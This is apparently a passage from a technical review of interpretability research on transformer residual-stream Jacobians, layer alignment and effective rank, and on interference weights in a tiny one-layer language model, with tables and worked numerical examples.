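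Leaving out the skip connection isolates what a block adds, but the next block receives the whole stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore studied the full Jacobian, the identity matrix plus the block's own response. If a block halves the first coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged, its own response is strongest in the direction where the full Jacobian is weakest.

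They calculated Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 short texts, and averaged them for each layer. They note that the linear maps that Fu and colleagues fitted in CAST explain only about 62% of the outputs of deeper layers. Their own method also misses the information that attention would bring in from earlier tokens, because they pass each token through a block alone.

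The following table gives the write-to-read alignment of neighbouring layers, measured as the projection kernel of 64 leading directions divided by 64.

| Model | Chance | Full Jacobian | Without the skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Llama's layers were almost exactly at chance, and Gemma's full Jacobians were slightly below it. OLMo was an exception, with alignment reaching 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 without the skip connection, still far from the maximum of 1.

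This doesn't contradict the coupling that Aubry and colleagues found. Their score can be 1 even if neither block reads what the other writes, as in the earlier example of two layers that both use the matrix A. But to explain how the stream grows, they assume that each block also writes to the directions it reads. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the skip connection in Llama, the overlap between a block's 64 leading read and write directions stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

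They also multiplied the full Jacobians of all the layers together to see how many directions a change at the input can affect after the last layer. The effective rank of this product, computed from squared singular values, was about 7 in Llama, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterward. Their method kept at most 512 singular values, so the true effective rank for the untrained network could be higher.

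Such narrowing can occur even if no single layer has a low effective rank. For example, a layer with strengths 2 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.65 by the same definition. If the layer's output directions match its input directions, the product of ten identical copies has strengths 1,024 and 1 and an effective rank of almost exactly 1.

One of Fernando and Guitchounts' control experiments helps separate the effect of individual layers from the effect of how they fit together. They rotated each layer's read and write directions by the same random rotation, chosen separately for each layer. This preserved each layer's singular values and the relation between its read and write directions, but removed any relation between the directions of different layers.

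| Model | Effective rank of the product | After random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 55.5 | 305 |

The value of 55.5 for OLMo differs from the earlier 42 because this experiment multiplied the layers in a separate calculation. Llama's product remained narrow after the rotations, so much of the narrowing comes from properties of the individual layers. In OLMo, most of the narrowing disappeared, so it depends heavily on the relation between layers, even though the average alignment of neighbouring full Jacobians was only 0.032. A low alignment score therefore does not rule out an important relation between layers. These results come from products of averaged linear maps, and Fernando and Guitchounts did not run the language models with rotated layers.

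### When a large weight does no work

A Jacobian shows how a layer responds, but not whether the response improves the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined this for individual connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation layers, so they could multiply its matrices directly.

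They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate it using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They kept the remaining error as a separate correction. Then they calculated a virtual weight for every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and output scores. This expanded the 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

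The 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total, so training cannot set them all independently. Suppose the token "sol" adds (1, 0) to a stream with two entries, "IN" adds (0.6, 0.8), and the score for the output "utions" is 5 times the first entry. The score for "utions" after "sol" is 5, which helps to complete "solutions". But "IN" also raises that score by 3, because its vector overlaps with that of "sol". Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it links interpretable parts through the stream but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

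In the trained model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify interference. Effectiveness estimates how much the predicted probabilities would change without a given weight. For a direct connection of strength w to an output token with probability p, it is the average over all the data of

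½ w² p(1 − p)

counting only positions where the input token occurs. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

Suppose the connection from "IN" to "utions" has a strength of 3 and "utions" has a probability of 0.00001, while the connection to "E" has a strength of 1 and "E" has a probability of 0.1. At each occurrence of "IN", the effectiveness is about 0.000045 for "utions" and 0.045 for "E". The larger weight has a thousand times less effect because other paths have already made "utions" very unlikely. Removing it would lower the loss by only about 0.00001 at each occurrence, so there is little pressure in training to correct it. In the real model, this weight is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

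Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights raised the scores of Chinese characters for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but they raised the scores of Arabic characters for one that responds to word endings in French and other European languages. Effectiveness predicted whether a weight was helpful better than size did. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, though those of moderate effectiveness were a mixture.

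When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss on held-out text rose by about 0.01 nats, or a 1% increase in perplexity. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more at every level. Removing 70% still leaves about 99 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights had a positive average helpfulness, so removing only the interference would still leave a very large number of connections to interpret.

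Another feature shows how paths can cancel. It responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest direct inputs come from a token's position in the text. Attention brings in a second input from position that almost exactly cancels the first. The feature depends more on attention to detect nearby code, and on direct negative weights that stop it from responding to other kinds of white space. A list of its strongest weights would wrongly suggest that it depends on position.

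The distinction between strength and effectiveness also applies to singular directions. A component that links two heads may have a high composition score but contribute nothing if its read direction is never active or if the prediction does not depend on what it writes. One could estimate its effectiveness from its strength, the size of its inputs and the effect of its output on the predicted probabilities, then check the estimate by removing the component, as in the experiments on attention heads. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

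However, the 70% figure does not carry over. The 16.8 million direct connections between tokens come from a product with at most 256 singular directions, and each direction can contribute to every connection. The same direction may raise both the useful score for "E" and the harmful score for "utions", so deleting it would remove both contributions. Turner and colleagues similarly note that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing one virtual weight.

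The model also has only one layer, so the experiment cannot show how often alignment between two layers is only interference. A study of this in a deeper model could use Bushnaq and colleagues' rank-1 parts instead of singular directions. These parts need not be perpendicular, there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, and training selects them by their effect on the model's output. Turner and colleagues expect interference between such parts too.
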